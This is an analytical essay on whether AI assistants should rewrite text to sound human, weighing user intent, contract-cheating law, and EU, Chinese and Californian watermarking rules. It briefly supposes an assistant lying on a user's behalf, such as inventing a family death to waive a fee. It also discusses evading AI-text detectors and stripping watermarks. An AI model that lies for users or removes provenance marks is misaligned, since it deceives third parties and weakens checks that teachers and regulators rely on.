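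The argument from honesty also does not apply when the assistant acts on the user's behalf. If the applicant has it answer a question on an online form about whether they used AI, and it enters "no", the assistant itself makes the false statement. Clubic reports a similar example from OpenAI's new Spec. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

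A sensible version of the permissive position therefore has to distinguish between improving the applicant's letter and answering the employer's form. The applicant can still decide what to tell the employer, but the assistant should not lie on the form for them. When it reaches the form, the assistant also knows that there is a recipient who wants to know about AI use, two of the facts it lacked in the chat.

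### Editors, translators and ghostwriters

People have long helped others with their writing without taking responsibility for how the writer uses it. An editor who improves the English in a job applicant's letter doesn't normally ask whether the employer allows editing. A translator is not to blame if the applicant lied about their experience in the original. A ghostwriter writes the whole text for someone else to sign, and readers in some fields expect this. If a person does nothing wrong by making stiff English sound natural, it is hard to see why software should have to refuse to do it.

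The 2024 draft of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly compares the assistant to a "talented, high-integrity employee" and the ChatGPT user to its manager. The employee may suggest a different course when a request conflicts with broader objectives or boundaries, but respects the manager's final decision.

An editor usually knows much more about the job, though. Someone who edits a student's essay can generally tell that it is coursework, and may have met the student or seen earlier drafts. Some universities also tell proofreaders how far they may go. An editor therefore has a chance to notice a problem and turn the work down. An assistant that receives only one paragraph may bear less responsibility for how the text is used, but it is also less likely to prevent cheating.

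Few students would pay an editor for every weekly essay, because it would be expensive and slow. An assistant can rewrite an essay in seconds, often for free. Teachers could perhaps tolerate the occasional student with a paid helper, but may find it much harder to assess a class in which everyone has help. The low price also makes some competitions fairer, because applicants writing in a second language can now get help that richer applicants could always buy.

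The scale of AI assistants is a reason to choose their default behaviour carefully, but it doesn't by itself favour a lenient or a strict default. When a human editor makes a bad decision, it affects one client, and another editor may decide differently. OpenAI describes its models as serving hundreds of millions of users, so a change in their default behaviour affects all these people at once. A default that is too lenient may make cheating easier in thousands of schools, while one that is too strict will give an applicant the same refusal however many times they try.

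The comparison with an editor is good evidence that rewriting someone's words isn't inherently deceptive. It is much less useful to a company deciding how its product should handle millions of rewriting requests, because no editor has had to make that decision.

### Is the ignorance too convenient?

Critics could call this wilful blindness. In law, someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it may be treated as if they knew. The usual example is a courier who accepts a large fee to carry a suitcase and takes care not to look inside. A rule that the assistant must never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse can look like the same deliberate avoidance.

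The comparison with a wilfully blind courier is weak when a user asks for a rewrite without saying what it's for. The courier could open the suitcase, whereas the assistant could only ask the user and couldn't check the answer. The courier also has reason to suspect this particular suitcase. Some people who ask for more human prose intend to cheat, but the assistant has no evidence that this user is one of them, and helping despite that general risk isn't wilful blindness.

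The charge is stronger against the provider. A company that monitors its service could estimate how often users paste in an essay question, ask for an answer, have it humanized and then ask about AI-text detectors. It may not know which of these users are breaking a rule, but it can hardly claim to have as little information as a model given only one paragraph.

Leaving disclosure to the user is harder to defend when the chat already shows that the user plans to misrepresent authorship. If a student uploads a syllabus that bans AI and asks for an essay she can hand in as her own, an assistant that always helps must disregard what she has just told it. Supporters then have to argue that her use of the text is none of the assistant's business, even when it knows what she plans.

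OpenAI provides some support for this argument. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model must not take on the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". But the examples given are whistleblowing and vigilantism, and declining to write an essay is neither. OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason not to refuse every humanizing request, since one teacher may forbid AI while another requires it, and a blanket refusal would impose the first teacher's rule on both classes. But it gives an assistant little reason to ignore the syllabus, because taking the syllabus into account would mean applying the rule of the student's own course.

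Another objection is that providers profit from ignoring violations. A user who gets a convincing rewrite may come back and pay for a subscription. The ban in the terms costs the company little and gives it something to point to when a university complains. One of OpenAI's stated goals for the Model Spec is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, and even a rarely enforced ban could help with that.

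OpenAI tells the model not to pursue revenue for the company. In one example, a user who is short of money and wants help polishing e-mails asks about upgrading, and the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI has also committed to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. These promises don't answer the objection, because they concern the model's behaviour within a conversation and don't show why the company chose to allow some requests and refuse others.

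A rule can be right even if it is profitable. A public library that offered a free assistant would receive the same five-word request, know just as little about the sender, and have much the same reasons to help.

The profit motive gives outsiders a reason to doubt the provider's assurance that it deals with misuse elsewhere. OpenAI's division of labour relies on that assurance, because it leaves to monitoring and account penalties what the model can't do. A provider could make the claim easier to believe by publishing how many accounts it has warned or closed for academic dishonesty, and how it found them. If the number were close to zero, users and schools would be doing nearly all the work of preventing misrepresentation. That might still be the best available arrangement, but the provider should then say that it leaves nearly all of that work to them.

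## The case for deciding by the user's stated purpose

Under an intent-based rule, the assistant helps as it would under the permissive position, unless a user states or plainly reveals a plan to deceive somebody about who wrote the text. Of the four requesters, only the student whose course bans AI is likely to be refused, and only if she explains what the rewrite is for.

Supporters can accept that the model cannot check a user's purpose. They argue that it doesn't need to when the user volunteers a dishonest one, because few honest people announce a plan to cheat.

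### OpenAI's rule on stated intent

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a rule of this kind for "illicit" behaviour. The assistant should refuse once a user indicates illicit intent, because "helping would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". When the intent is unclear, the assistant should usually assume the best and comply.

The rule explains the other half of the bomb example, in which the assistant refuses someone who asks for help building the spherical bomb and wants its volume so they can buy enough explosives. The refusal keeps the assistant from knowingly taking part. It can hardly be meant to keep the formula from the bomb-maker, since 4/3 π*r*³ is in any school geometry book.

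OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the assistant says it can't help with a bomb and then gives the volume anyway, in case the user was "just asking" about a sphere. Similarly, an assistant that told a student "I can't help you cheat, but here is a more natural version of your paragraph" would still give her everything she asked for.

OpenAI's models don't always comply with the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, with another model as the grader. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. But the test averaged fewer than three prompts per point, and the prompts were simple everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. We therefore can't infer much from the overall figure about how reliably a model would refuse a student who mentions the ban halfway through a long chat.

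### Is breaking a course rule illicit?

The rule doesn't define "illicit". In ordinary English the word can mean forbidden by rules or custom as well as by law, so breaking a course ban on AI may or may not count as illicit. If it doesn't, and nothing else in the chain of command requires a refusal, the assistant should do the rewrite even for a student who admits to cheating.

The examples favour a narrow reading, since bombs, drugs, shoplifting and a forged signature all involve actual or likely crimes. The rule is also root-level, which means neither users nor developers can override it. OpenAI reserves that level mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command, and handing in a dishonest history essay is usually none of these. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 revision puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when explaining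 the purpose of root-level rules, which also supports a narrow reading.

Another example suggests that a stated plan to deceive isn't enough by itself to justify refusing. A developer tells the model to act as "Fred", a bot built on GPT-4, and says the company doesn't want users to know what Fred is built on. When a user asks, OpenAI's approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot. OpenAI adds only that misleading people with the model's output may break its usage policies. It would be a little strange to allow this but treat a student's plan to conceal where an essay came from as obviously illicit. One difference is that a company has an ordinary commercial interest in keeping its suppliers secret, whereas the student is breaking a rule she agreed to.

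OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives some support to a broader reading. It says that the preamble, whose goals include empowering users, preventing serious harm and protecting the company's licence to operate, should help to resolve ambiguity in how the Spec applies. Empowering users favours giving the student her rewrite, but protecting the company favours refusing, since a screenshot of ChatGPT helping a student hide cheating she had admitted to would be embarrassing. Preventing serious harm matters more for some courses than others. A bicycle essay is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a nursing student who cheats on an assessment of drug dosages might.

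The principles on social norms that Infobae lists among the 2026 additions could also support refusal. But a model can follow social norms in its own conduct without refusing to help every user who breaks one.

The narrow reading seems better supported. OpenAI's rule is therefore a good template for judging requests by intent, but it probably doesn't cover coursework. Refusing the student would need a separate argument that knowingly helping with a small and mostly lawful deception is wrong.

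### How knowledge makes a helper complicit

That argument comes from the ethics of complicity, which concerns people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has done humanitarian work, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. A helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for their own act, how much that act contributes to the wrong, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility depends partly on what the helper knew or should have known.

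The student's explanation changes what the assistant knows. Before she gives it, the assistant has only a paragraph and a request that many honest people send. Afterwards, it knows what wrong she intends and how the rewrite would help her do it. The edit is the same in both cases, but a human editor who made it after hearing the explanation would be more to blame than one who made it before.

How much the assistant contributes to the deception also matters. A shop that sells the student printer paper helps her produce the essay, but any paper would do, and it does nothing to hide who wrote the essay. The rewrite removes the features most likely to make her teacher suspicious, so it contributes more directly to her plan than the paper does, though less than writing the whole essay for her would.

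The other two considerations weaken the charge of complicity. One dishonest essay is normally a minor wrong, and the assistant doesn't share the student's purpose in any strong sense, since it has no interest in her passing the course. The complicity argument therefore supports only a fairly weak duty to decline, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. But when the student admits she intends to deceive, there is little benefit to weigh against that duty, because the rewrite would mainly help the deception succeed.

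Replaceability is harder to assess. Lepora and Goodin hold that a contribution can make someone complicit without being strictly necessary to the wrong, so on their account the helper isn't fully excused just because the student can probably get the rewrite elsewhere. Otherwise, if two people both offered to drive a getaway car, neither would be complicit, because the other was available.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job researching them, and says that if George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only outcomes mattered, George should accept, since he would do the work more slowly than the other chemist. Williams thought this left out George's special responsibility for what he does, rather than for what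 other people do.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to software. George's refusal matters to Williams partly because it expresses convictions George has built his life around. Whatever we think of a model's values, its answer to the student mostly reflects its training. The argument works better if we treat the provider as the helper. OpenAI chooses the default, takes the subscription fee and has told users not to cheat. It can reasonably decide that its product won't knowingly help them cheat, much as a printing firm can refuse to print forged certificates even if the customer could go to another printer.

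The provider knows that some students will confess, but it doesn't know about this particular student, whose confession is in a chat that probably no employee will ever read. It seems fair to combine the provider's general knowledge with the details the model has, because the provider designed the system that receives the message and could train it to respond. Similarly, a firm can't easily excuse itself by saying its directors never heard about a fraud that a customer described to its receptionist.

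### What contract-cheating law requires a helper to know

Legislators have already had to decide how much paid helpers must know before the law holds them responsible for contract cheating, which means getting someone else, usually for money, to do one's coursework. The businesses that sell this service are often called essay mills.

In England, the Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 makes it an offence to provide or arrange, in commercial circumstances, a service that completes all or part of an assignment a student must complete personally, if the result could not reasonably count as the student's own work. Offenders face a fine, and advertising such a service is a separate offence. These offences target the seller, and the college deals with the student.

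A seller can be guilty even if the student doesn't confess. Broadly, sellers have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence, that the service would be used in this way.

Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Act 2011 (TEQSA Act) has covered cheating services since a 2020 amendment. It applies to work that is, or could reasonably be regarded as, a substantial part of an assessment that higher education students must do themselves. Providing such work commercially can bring up to two years in prison and a fine, and providing it for free can still bring a civil penalty. Sellers can't defend themselves by saying they never asked what an essay was for if the order made it obvious.

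Both laws are stricter than a rule based only on declared intent. Suppose a customer sends a writing service an essay question with a module code, a word limit and a deadline. Under English law, the service would struggle to show reasonable diligence if it wrote the essay. OpenAI's assistant would still be expected to assume good intent if it received the same details.

Part of this difference is justified. Hardly any course lets students buy finished essays, so almost every order an essay mill receives for marked work breaks the rules. Many courses do allow some use of AI, and some require it. An assistant can tell from a module code that the text is coursework, but not whether the course allows the help.

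It is unclear whether either law covers AI tools. Neither offence requires a human to do the writing, so an essay mill that has ChatGPT write its essays is still covered. But legislators wrote both laws before ChatGPT existed, with essay mills in mind. A prosecutor would have to treat the company behind a general assistant as the provider of a cheating service. The company would presumably reply that it sells a general tool and does not complete assignments for students. That defence would be harder to make for a website that takes essay questions and promises undetectable coursework.

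These laws apply less clearly to humanizing an essay than to writing one. If a student pastes in a finished draft and asks for plainer wording, it is debatable whether the assistant has completed part of the assignment or only edited it. The laws are useful here mainly as a precedent, because they show that legislators were willing to hold a helper responsible for another person's academic deception, even when the purpose was obvious but unstated.

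### Five ways to ask for the same rewrite

To respond to a user's purpose, the assistant needs some idea of how much a request reveals about that purpose. Any of the following five messages could accompany the bicycle paragraph.

| Wording | What it reveals | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Make this warmer." | A preference about tone | Rewrite it |
| "Make this sound less like AI." | The user thinks it reads like AI and doesn't want it to | Rewrite it, asking for real details |
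| "Rewrite this so the detector won't flag it." | The user expects or fears a detector, for reasons unknown | Improve the writing, and say that a low score doesn't prove authorship |
| "I'm handing this in as my own work, so make it sound like me." | A recipient and a claim of authorship, but no rule about AI | Usually rewrite it, and mention that the recipient may require permission or credit |
| "My course bans AI and I must hide that I used it." | A recipient, a rule and a plan to conceal the breach | Decline the rewrite and offer other help |

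The fourth message is the hardest because its meaning depends on the rest of the chat. If the student pasted in her own draft, "my own work" is mostly true. If the assistant wrote the entire essay ten minutes earlier, she has come close to saying that she will misrepresent authorship. Even then, her course might allow AI drafts, and she may only mean that she is responsible for the content. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable for the assistant to mention the rules.

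The third message is less incriminating than it looks, because people who wrote every word themselves also worry about detectors, including both the flagged student and Miles Pulvers, the student in Boston. A marketer may have a client who checks all copy with one.

A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a user plans to deceive someone after we have seen their wording:

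odds after = odds before × Pr(wording, given a plan to deceive) / Pr(wording, given no such plan)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask for humanized text and 300 of them plan to misrepresent authorship. If 20% of those 300 mention a detector, compared with 10% of the other 700, then 130 people mention one, and 60 of them plan to deceive. The chance that someone is planning to deceive is therefore 30% in the whole group and about 46% (60/130) among those who mention a detector. An assistant that refused all 130 would turn away more honest people (70) than dishonest ones (60).

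For the phrase to make dishonesty 90% likely, dishonest users would have to be 21 times as likely as honest users to use it. That seems implausible while detectors wrongly flag people and the press reports on those mistakes.

The fifth message, by contrast, is strong evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 5% of the dishonest group write something like it, compared with 0.1% of the others, who might be testing the model or writing a scene about a cheating student. That ratio of 50 raises the probability that the user is dishonest from 30% to about 96%. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because an honest user has very little reason to send this message in earnest.

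An honest student might send a request that looks like an attempt to cheat. If a detector wrongly flagged her essay, she could write, "My course bans AI, a detector flagged my essay, and I need it to pass." She mentions a ban and wants to get past a detector, but she isn't lying about who wrote the essay. An assistant that refused because it assumed she had cheated would repeat the detector's mistake. It still shouldn't rewrite the essay, because that would put AI text into work that contained none. It could help her collect her drafts, notes and version history, and explain that it is leaving her sentences alone because of the ban.

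Users can also reveal a purpose without stating it, as when an assistant remembers from an earlier chat that a student's syllabus bans AI. According to Infobae, the 2026 Spec says that a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. The assistant could likewise tell the student that it is assuming the essay is for that course. If she answers that it is for a different one, she might be lying, but the assistant would at least not refuse an honest student because of a rule that doesn't apply to her.

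### Answers between rewriting and refusing

An intent-based rule allows responses between a finished rewrite and a refusal. In the example of the doctor's signature, OpenAI counts a refusal with no further help as a violation. The assistant should also offer information on appeals, patient advocates or the hospital's billing department, because getting an insurance claim approved is an acceptable goal.

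The student under the ban may also have an acceptable goal. She may need to pass, may have run out of time, or may not know how to start. The assistant could help her ask the teacher for an extension, or explain how people usually plan a personal essay. It could also ask her what happened at the workshop and let her write up the answers herself.

The assistant could also comment on a draft the user wrote herself, saying that the second paragraph repeats the first or that the ending is vague. Feedback keeps the assistant's sentences out of her essay, so she has less authorship to misrepresent. But a complete ban on AI presumably covers feedback too, and the assistant should say so if it knows about the ban. The strictest rules may forbid even general advice on planning an essay.

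When the user hasn't revealed a plan to deceive, the assistant can rewrite the text and mention disclosure. A single sentence is enough, such as "If you're submitting this for a course, check whether you need to say that you used AI." The applicant could ignore this or find it useful. The assistant could then offer a disclosure note, for example:

> I wrote this letter from my own notes and used an AI assistant to improve the English.

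This might appeal to people who are willing to disclose but don't know how to without sounding guilty. The note has to be accurate. If the assistant composed the letter from three bullet points, "improve the English" understates what it did, and the assistant should suggest a different sentence. A note also can't make a banned use permitted, but the student would be breaking the rule openly instead of hiding it, and her teacher could deal with that.

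These reminders would irritate users if every request triggered one. The marketer does not need to hear about course rules each time they ask for help with a stiff newsletter. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should provide the plan, and opening with ethical questions about tobacco counts as a violation.

Anthropic worries that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the user. A compulsory disclosure warning on every humanized paragraph could have the same effect, which is another reason to avoid one. It makes more sense to mention disclosure when the user refers to a teacher, employer or other recipient who may have a rule about AI use.

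### Does the rule punish only the candid?

The most obvious objection is that users will stop admitting what the rewrite is for. A student who is refused can open a new chat, paste in the same paragraph without mentioning her course, and probably get her rewrite. Experienced cheats will already know this, so the rule will mostly catch people who are new to AI or unusually frank. Users may also learn that it is safer to tell an assistant as little as possible, which makes it worse at helping with everything else.

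Confessions can also come from people who are trying to behave well. A student might write, "My course bans AI, but I only want my grammar fixed. Is that all right?" If the assistant treats any mention of a ban as proof of guilt, she gets less help than a classmate who says nothing, so the assistant should apply the rule carefully. She has asked about the ban and hasn't described a plan to hide anything. The assistant should answer her question and suggest that she check with the teacher before it edits the text.

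If it became widely known that mentioning a detector leads to refusals, dishonest users would have the most reason to leave it out, while a wrongly flagged student might think her innocence was a reason to mention it. Suppose the share of dishonest users who mention a detector falls from 20% to 5%, and the share among other users stays at 10%. Of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 15 dishonest users and 70 others would then mention one. The chance that a user who mentions a detector is dishonest would be about 18%, compared with 30% for all users in the example. An assistant that still refused whenever a user mentioned a detector would be refusing people who were less likely than average to be dishonest.

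This happens less easily when users say outright that they plan to misrepresent who wrote the text. Fewer people will say so if it leads to a refusal, but nearly all who do will still mean it. The rule should therefore depend on stated plans rather than suspicious-sounding words, even though it will then apply to very few requests.

Deleting the sentence also doesn't always work within the same chat. When it is hard to tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. That guidance is about conflicting instructions, but it would be odd to treat facts the opposite way. If the student writes "forget what I said about my course, just make it sound natural", she has withdrawn the remark without changing what she plans to do, so the assistant should still decline. She can get around this by opening a new chat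 without memory, which takes a few seconds.

Supporters have a better reply: refusing to help with a deception the user has admitted to can be right even if it stops nobody. A taxi driver who learns that a passenger is on the way to rob a bank should not agree to wait outside. The driver would have waited for a robber who kept the plan secret, but we don't usually think this makes the refusal unfair, or that the driver should wait for both, because the driver's choice depends on what the driver knows. OpenAI's refusal to calculate the volume of a sphere for someone who says they are making a bomb only makes sense on similar grounds.

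The analogy exaggerates the seriousness of cheating on coursework, and other considerations can more easily outweigh a lesser wrong, but there are few of them here. The student who confessed loses a rewrite that she planned to use dishonestly, and she can still get other help. The applicant, the marketer and the flagged student lose nothing if the assistant pays attention to what they wrote. The reply justifies refusing the fifth message, although it gives no reason to expect fewer dishonest essays.

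A provider might need a rule that users can't get around by changing their story. OpenAI has one for political persuasion. If a 41-year-old father of two asks the assistant to change his own mind about a candidate, it may give him general arguments but not ones tailored to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the policy by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but it accepts that firm rules make more sense when their absence would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. A student who deletes one sentence from her request to get her rewrite is responding to that incentive.

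## The case for refusing some rewrites whatever the purpose

Under an output-based rule, the student gains nothing by deleting a sentence from her request or making up a story, because the assistant considers only what it is asked to produce. The rule can still allow ordinary rewriting. The most plausible candidates for refusal are text tuned to pass a named AI-text detector, text with its watermark or label removed, and invented drafts or editing histories offered as proof that a person wrote something.

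### What a fixed rule offers

With a fixed rule, users can predict what the assistant will do. An applicant can know before opening the chat that the assistant will improve a letter but won't remove a label from it. The provider can also test such a rule more easily, because a grader only has to check whether the forbidden output appeared, not judge what the user meant.

Another argument is that marks of origin are a shared resource. Removing one watermark may do little harm, but watermarks are useful to teachers and editors only while most AI text keeps them. Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, half of them written by AI, and 450 of the AI essays still carry a watermark. Of the 550 unmarked essays, 50 (about 9%) are AI-written. If only 200 AI essays kept the watermark, 300 of the 800 unmarked essays (about 38%) would be AI-written. The absence of a watermark would then be much weaker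 evidence that a student wrote the essay, though the presence of one would be as strong evidence of AI use as before. This would hurt wrongly accused students, who could otherwise cite the lack of a watermark in their defense.

The law sometimes protects identifying marks in this way. Britain's Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002 makes it an offence to change a phone's unique identifying number without the manufacturer's consent, and prosecutors don't have to show that the phone was stolen. A few people may have harmless reasons for changing the number, but networks rely on the original to block stolen phones.

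If an assistant refuses a kind of rewrite whatever the purpose, it also refuses people who have honest reasons for asking. Such a rule therefore makes sense only if nearly everyone who asks plans to deceive somebody, or if the honest people lose very little when the assistant refuses.

### How the candidates fare with the four requesters

The table shows why each of the four might want the outputs on the list.

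| Requester | Text tuned to a named detector | Watermark or label removed | Invented drafts or editing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language job applicant | The employer may screen letters | A label may overstate how much the AI did | No obvious use |
| Marketer | A client may run all copy through a checker | A visible notice may spoil the newsletter's layout | No obvious use |
| Wrongly flagged student | She wants the false accusation to go away | Her own essay has no mark to remove | She may have kept no real drafts |
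| Student whose course bans AI | To hide that AI wrote the essay | To hide that AI wrote the essay | To support a false claim of authorship |

The case for refusing is strongest for invented draft histories. The flagged student is the only sympathetic person who might want one. She may have written her essay in a single sitting and, with nothing to show her teacher, ask for three plausible earlier versions. These would be false evidence that she wrote the essay, even though she did write it, and if the teacher found out, she would be guilty of a real offence. Fake histories also make genuine ones less convincing, and those are among the best defences an accused student has.

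The rule still needs careful wording. A writing teacher might want four successive drafts of the bicycle paragraph to show a class how revision works, and a ban on "invented drafts" would prevent this. A ban on drafts "offered as proof" would allow it, but whether that ban applies depends on what the user does later, which the assistant can't see. A better rule would forbid the parts that only a deceiver is likely to need, such as false dates or a file history of typing that never happened.

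The case for refusing to remove marks that identify text as AI-generated is nearly as clear. The applicant has a fair complaint if software has labelled a letter as AI-generated when the AI only tidied its grammar, but a more accurate label would solve this. The marketer may reasonably want a notice moved to the foot of the page. An assistant achieves little by refusing to remove a visible notice, since anyone can delete a line of text. The rule matters more for hidden marks, because most users can't remove them without help and they don't distract readers.

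An output-based rule should also cover adding a false watermark to human writing. Somebody who planted one in a classmate's essay could get the classmate accused of cheating. If this happened often, teachers could no longer trust the watermarks they found.

### Natural prose and low-scoring prose

Text tuned to a detector is a much worse candidate for the list. Three of the four requesters have understandable reasons to want it, and it is impossible to define from the text alone.

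Suppose the marketer asks for plainer wording and a student asks for a version that Pangram won't flag. The best answer to both could easily be the same paragraph. Under a rule that depends only on the output, the assistant must then either refuse both or help both. If it refuses only the student, the rule depends on intent, which the assistant is inferring from her wording. As the earlier calculation showed, mentioning a detector is weak evidence of dishonesty.

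A provider could try to avoid the problem by setting a numerical cutoff, such as refusing any rewrite that a detector would score as human. But good human writing usually scores as human, so the assistant would have to keep its prose recognizably stiff, and the applicant would be no better off. The rewrites that the rule forbids could also change whenever the detector's maker updated the software.

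Watermarks avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on how the prose sounds, so a model can write a plain, lively paragraph and still mark it. Since a statistical watermark lies in the choice of words, it makes sense to require every new version to carry its own mark. The humanized bicycle paragraph could then read exactly as the applicant wished, and somebody with the right key could still check where it came from. An assistant that marked its rewrites would have less reason to refuse requests about style.

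### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act follows roughly this approach, regulating the marking of AI text but not its style. Article 50(2) requires providers to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems generate or alter, and to make detection possible. The duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning.

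Humanizing can fall on either side of that line. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing as standard editing, but not material changes to a text's meaning, style or intent. Its examples of what providers must mark include rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. The bicycle rewrite clearly goes that far, since it adds events that weren't in the original. A version that kept every fact and only used plainer words is harder to classify, because the general definition refers to meaning, style *or* intent, while the example refers to style, structure *and* meaning.

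The Commission also lists AI translation among the exempt edits. An applicant who writes a letter in their first language and has an assistant translate it may therefore get an unmarked letter, while one who writes in stiff English and asks for a thorough rewrite gets a marked one. A recruiter might see little difference between the two letters. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's courts could reach a different view of which edits are exempt.

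Article 50(4) separately requires people and organizations that use AI professionally to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission expects the reviewer to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. The exemption also lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A newspaper that humanizes an approved article may therefore have to send it back to the editor or disclose the use of AI.

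The two students don't have to disclose anything under this law. The Commission gives homework as an example of personal use, which is exempt from the duties on users, although the provider must still mark the text. The applicant's letter is private correspondence and doesn't count as published. The marketer may have to disclose. Advertising copy is normally outside the duty, but the Commission's example of exempt copy excludes sustainability claims, and the original bicycle paragraph ends with one. A proper human review would remove the need for disclosure and would also catch the problem with the nine years in the shed.

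### The code of practice

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the marking duty into technical commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the Act.

Signatories commit to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which is about 150 words of English. The bicycle rewrite is shorter, at about 60 words, but a full application letter would usually exceed the threshold. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry attached data. A Word document or PDF also needs a digitally signed record in the file's data.

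The code also contains something close to an output-based rule. Signatories may not supply or promote tools designed to circumvent the marks. Their terms or documentation must forbid users from intentionally removing or tampering with file-data marks, and their own systems should preserve such marks in uploaded files where feasible. The code makes exceptions for legitimate work such as security audits and research, but otherwise the rule applies whatever the user's reason for removing the mark.

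The code is less clear about what should happen when somebody asks a general assistant to remove a mark. Its ban on tools applies more obviously to a product sold for removing watermarks than to ChatGPT or Claude, which aren't made for circumvention. But it would be strange for a signatory to forbid tampering in its terms and then train its assistant to tamper on request.

Article 50 presumably requires providers of commercial humanizers that serve customers in the EU to mark the output as AI-made, because these tools use AI to alter text, usually far beyond standard editing. Such a mark would defeat much of the purpose of buying a humanizer.

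The marking duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December, the only extension for Article 50 according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers those systems too. Regulators can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each provider's detector in turn.

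### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. Chatbots and similar services must put a visible notice on the text they generate and a hidden label in the metadata of any file. People who post AI content on online platforms must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the required labels, or give others tools or services for doing so.

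This ban is less strict than a purely output-based rule because the word "maliciously" makes the reason for removing the label matter. The measures also allow a provider to supply text without a visible notice if a user asks for it, once the user agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep records, including who received the text, for at least six months.

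This would suit the marketer, who could put the notice where it fits the newsletter's design. It resembles the permissive position, since the user decides how to tell readers. But the user has formally accepted a duty to label the text, and an investigator who finds it unlabelled has a record to follow. The duty to declare covers content posted on platforms, so it doesn't obviously apply to an essay a student hands to her teacher.

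California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Since 2 August 2026, it has required large providers to put hidden disclosures in the covered content their systems create and to offer a free detection tool. If a provider learns that a licensee has changed a system so that it can no longer add the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

### Why speech has a stricter rule than text

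OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make a similar distinction in a clause on Prompt-to-Voice, which lets business customers create synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated and must not intentionally remove or alter OpenAI's indicators of AI origin. They must also hold their own users to these requirements.

The clause covers what is done to the output, whatever the customer's purpose, so removing the indicator to make an audiobook sound smoother breaks it just as removing it for fraud does. It binds customers and doesn't tell a model what to refuse. The same document has no matching clause for text.

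Some of this difference is justified. A convincing synthetic voice can deceive a relative on the phone in a way that a well-written paragraph usually can't. People also mix their own sentences with AI text far more often than they splice their own speech into a synthetic recording, and a simple mark doesn't show who contributed what. According to Freshfields, the first draft of the EU code would have required publishers who label text to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" work, but the final version dropped this system.

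Text also has less room for a mark. In the watermark design described earlier, about half the words in unmarked text are favoured ones. Suppose the watermark raises this to 70%. A marked text of *n* words then exceeds the expected count by 0.2*n*, while the typical random variation in unmarked text is 0.5√*n*. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the signal:

0.2*n* / 0.5√*n* = 0.4√*n*

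At 200 words the signal is about 5.7 times the typical variation, which almost never happens by chance. At 50 words it is only 2.8 times, and about one unmarked passage in 300 would contain as many favoured words. A university checking thousands of short answers would get too many false alarms, which helps explain why the code exempts short texts. A few seconds of audio give the designer far more data to mark.

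### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI could watermark text years before the EU required it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year (*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It*). According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

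OpenAI then explained its position in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said that watermarking was highly accurate but easy for bad actors to get around, and that it was still considering the method while researching alternatives. It also worried that watermarking could stigmatize AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers.

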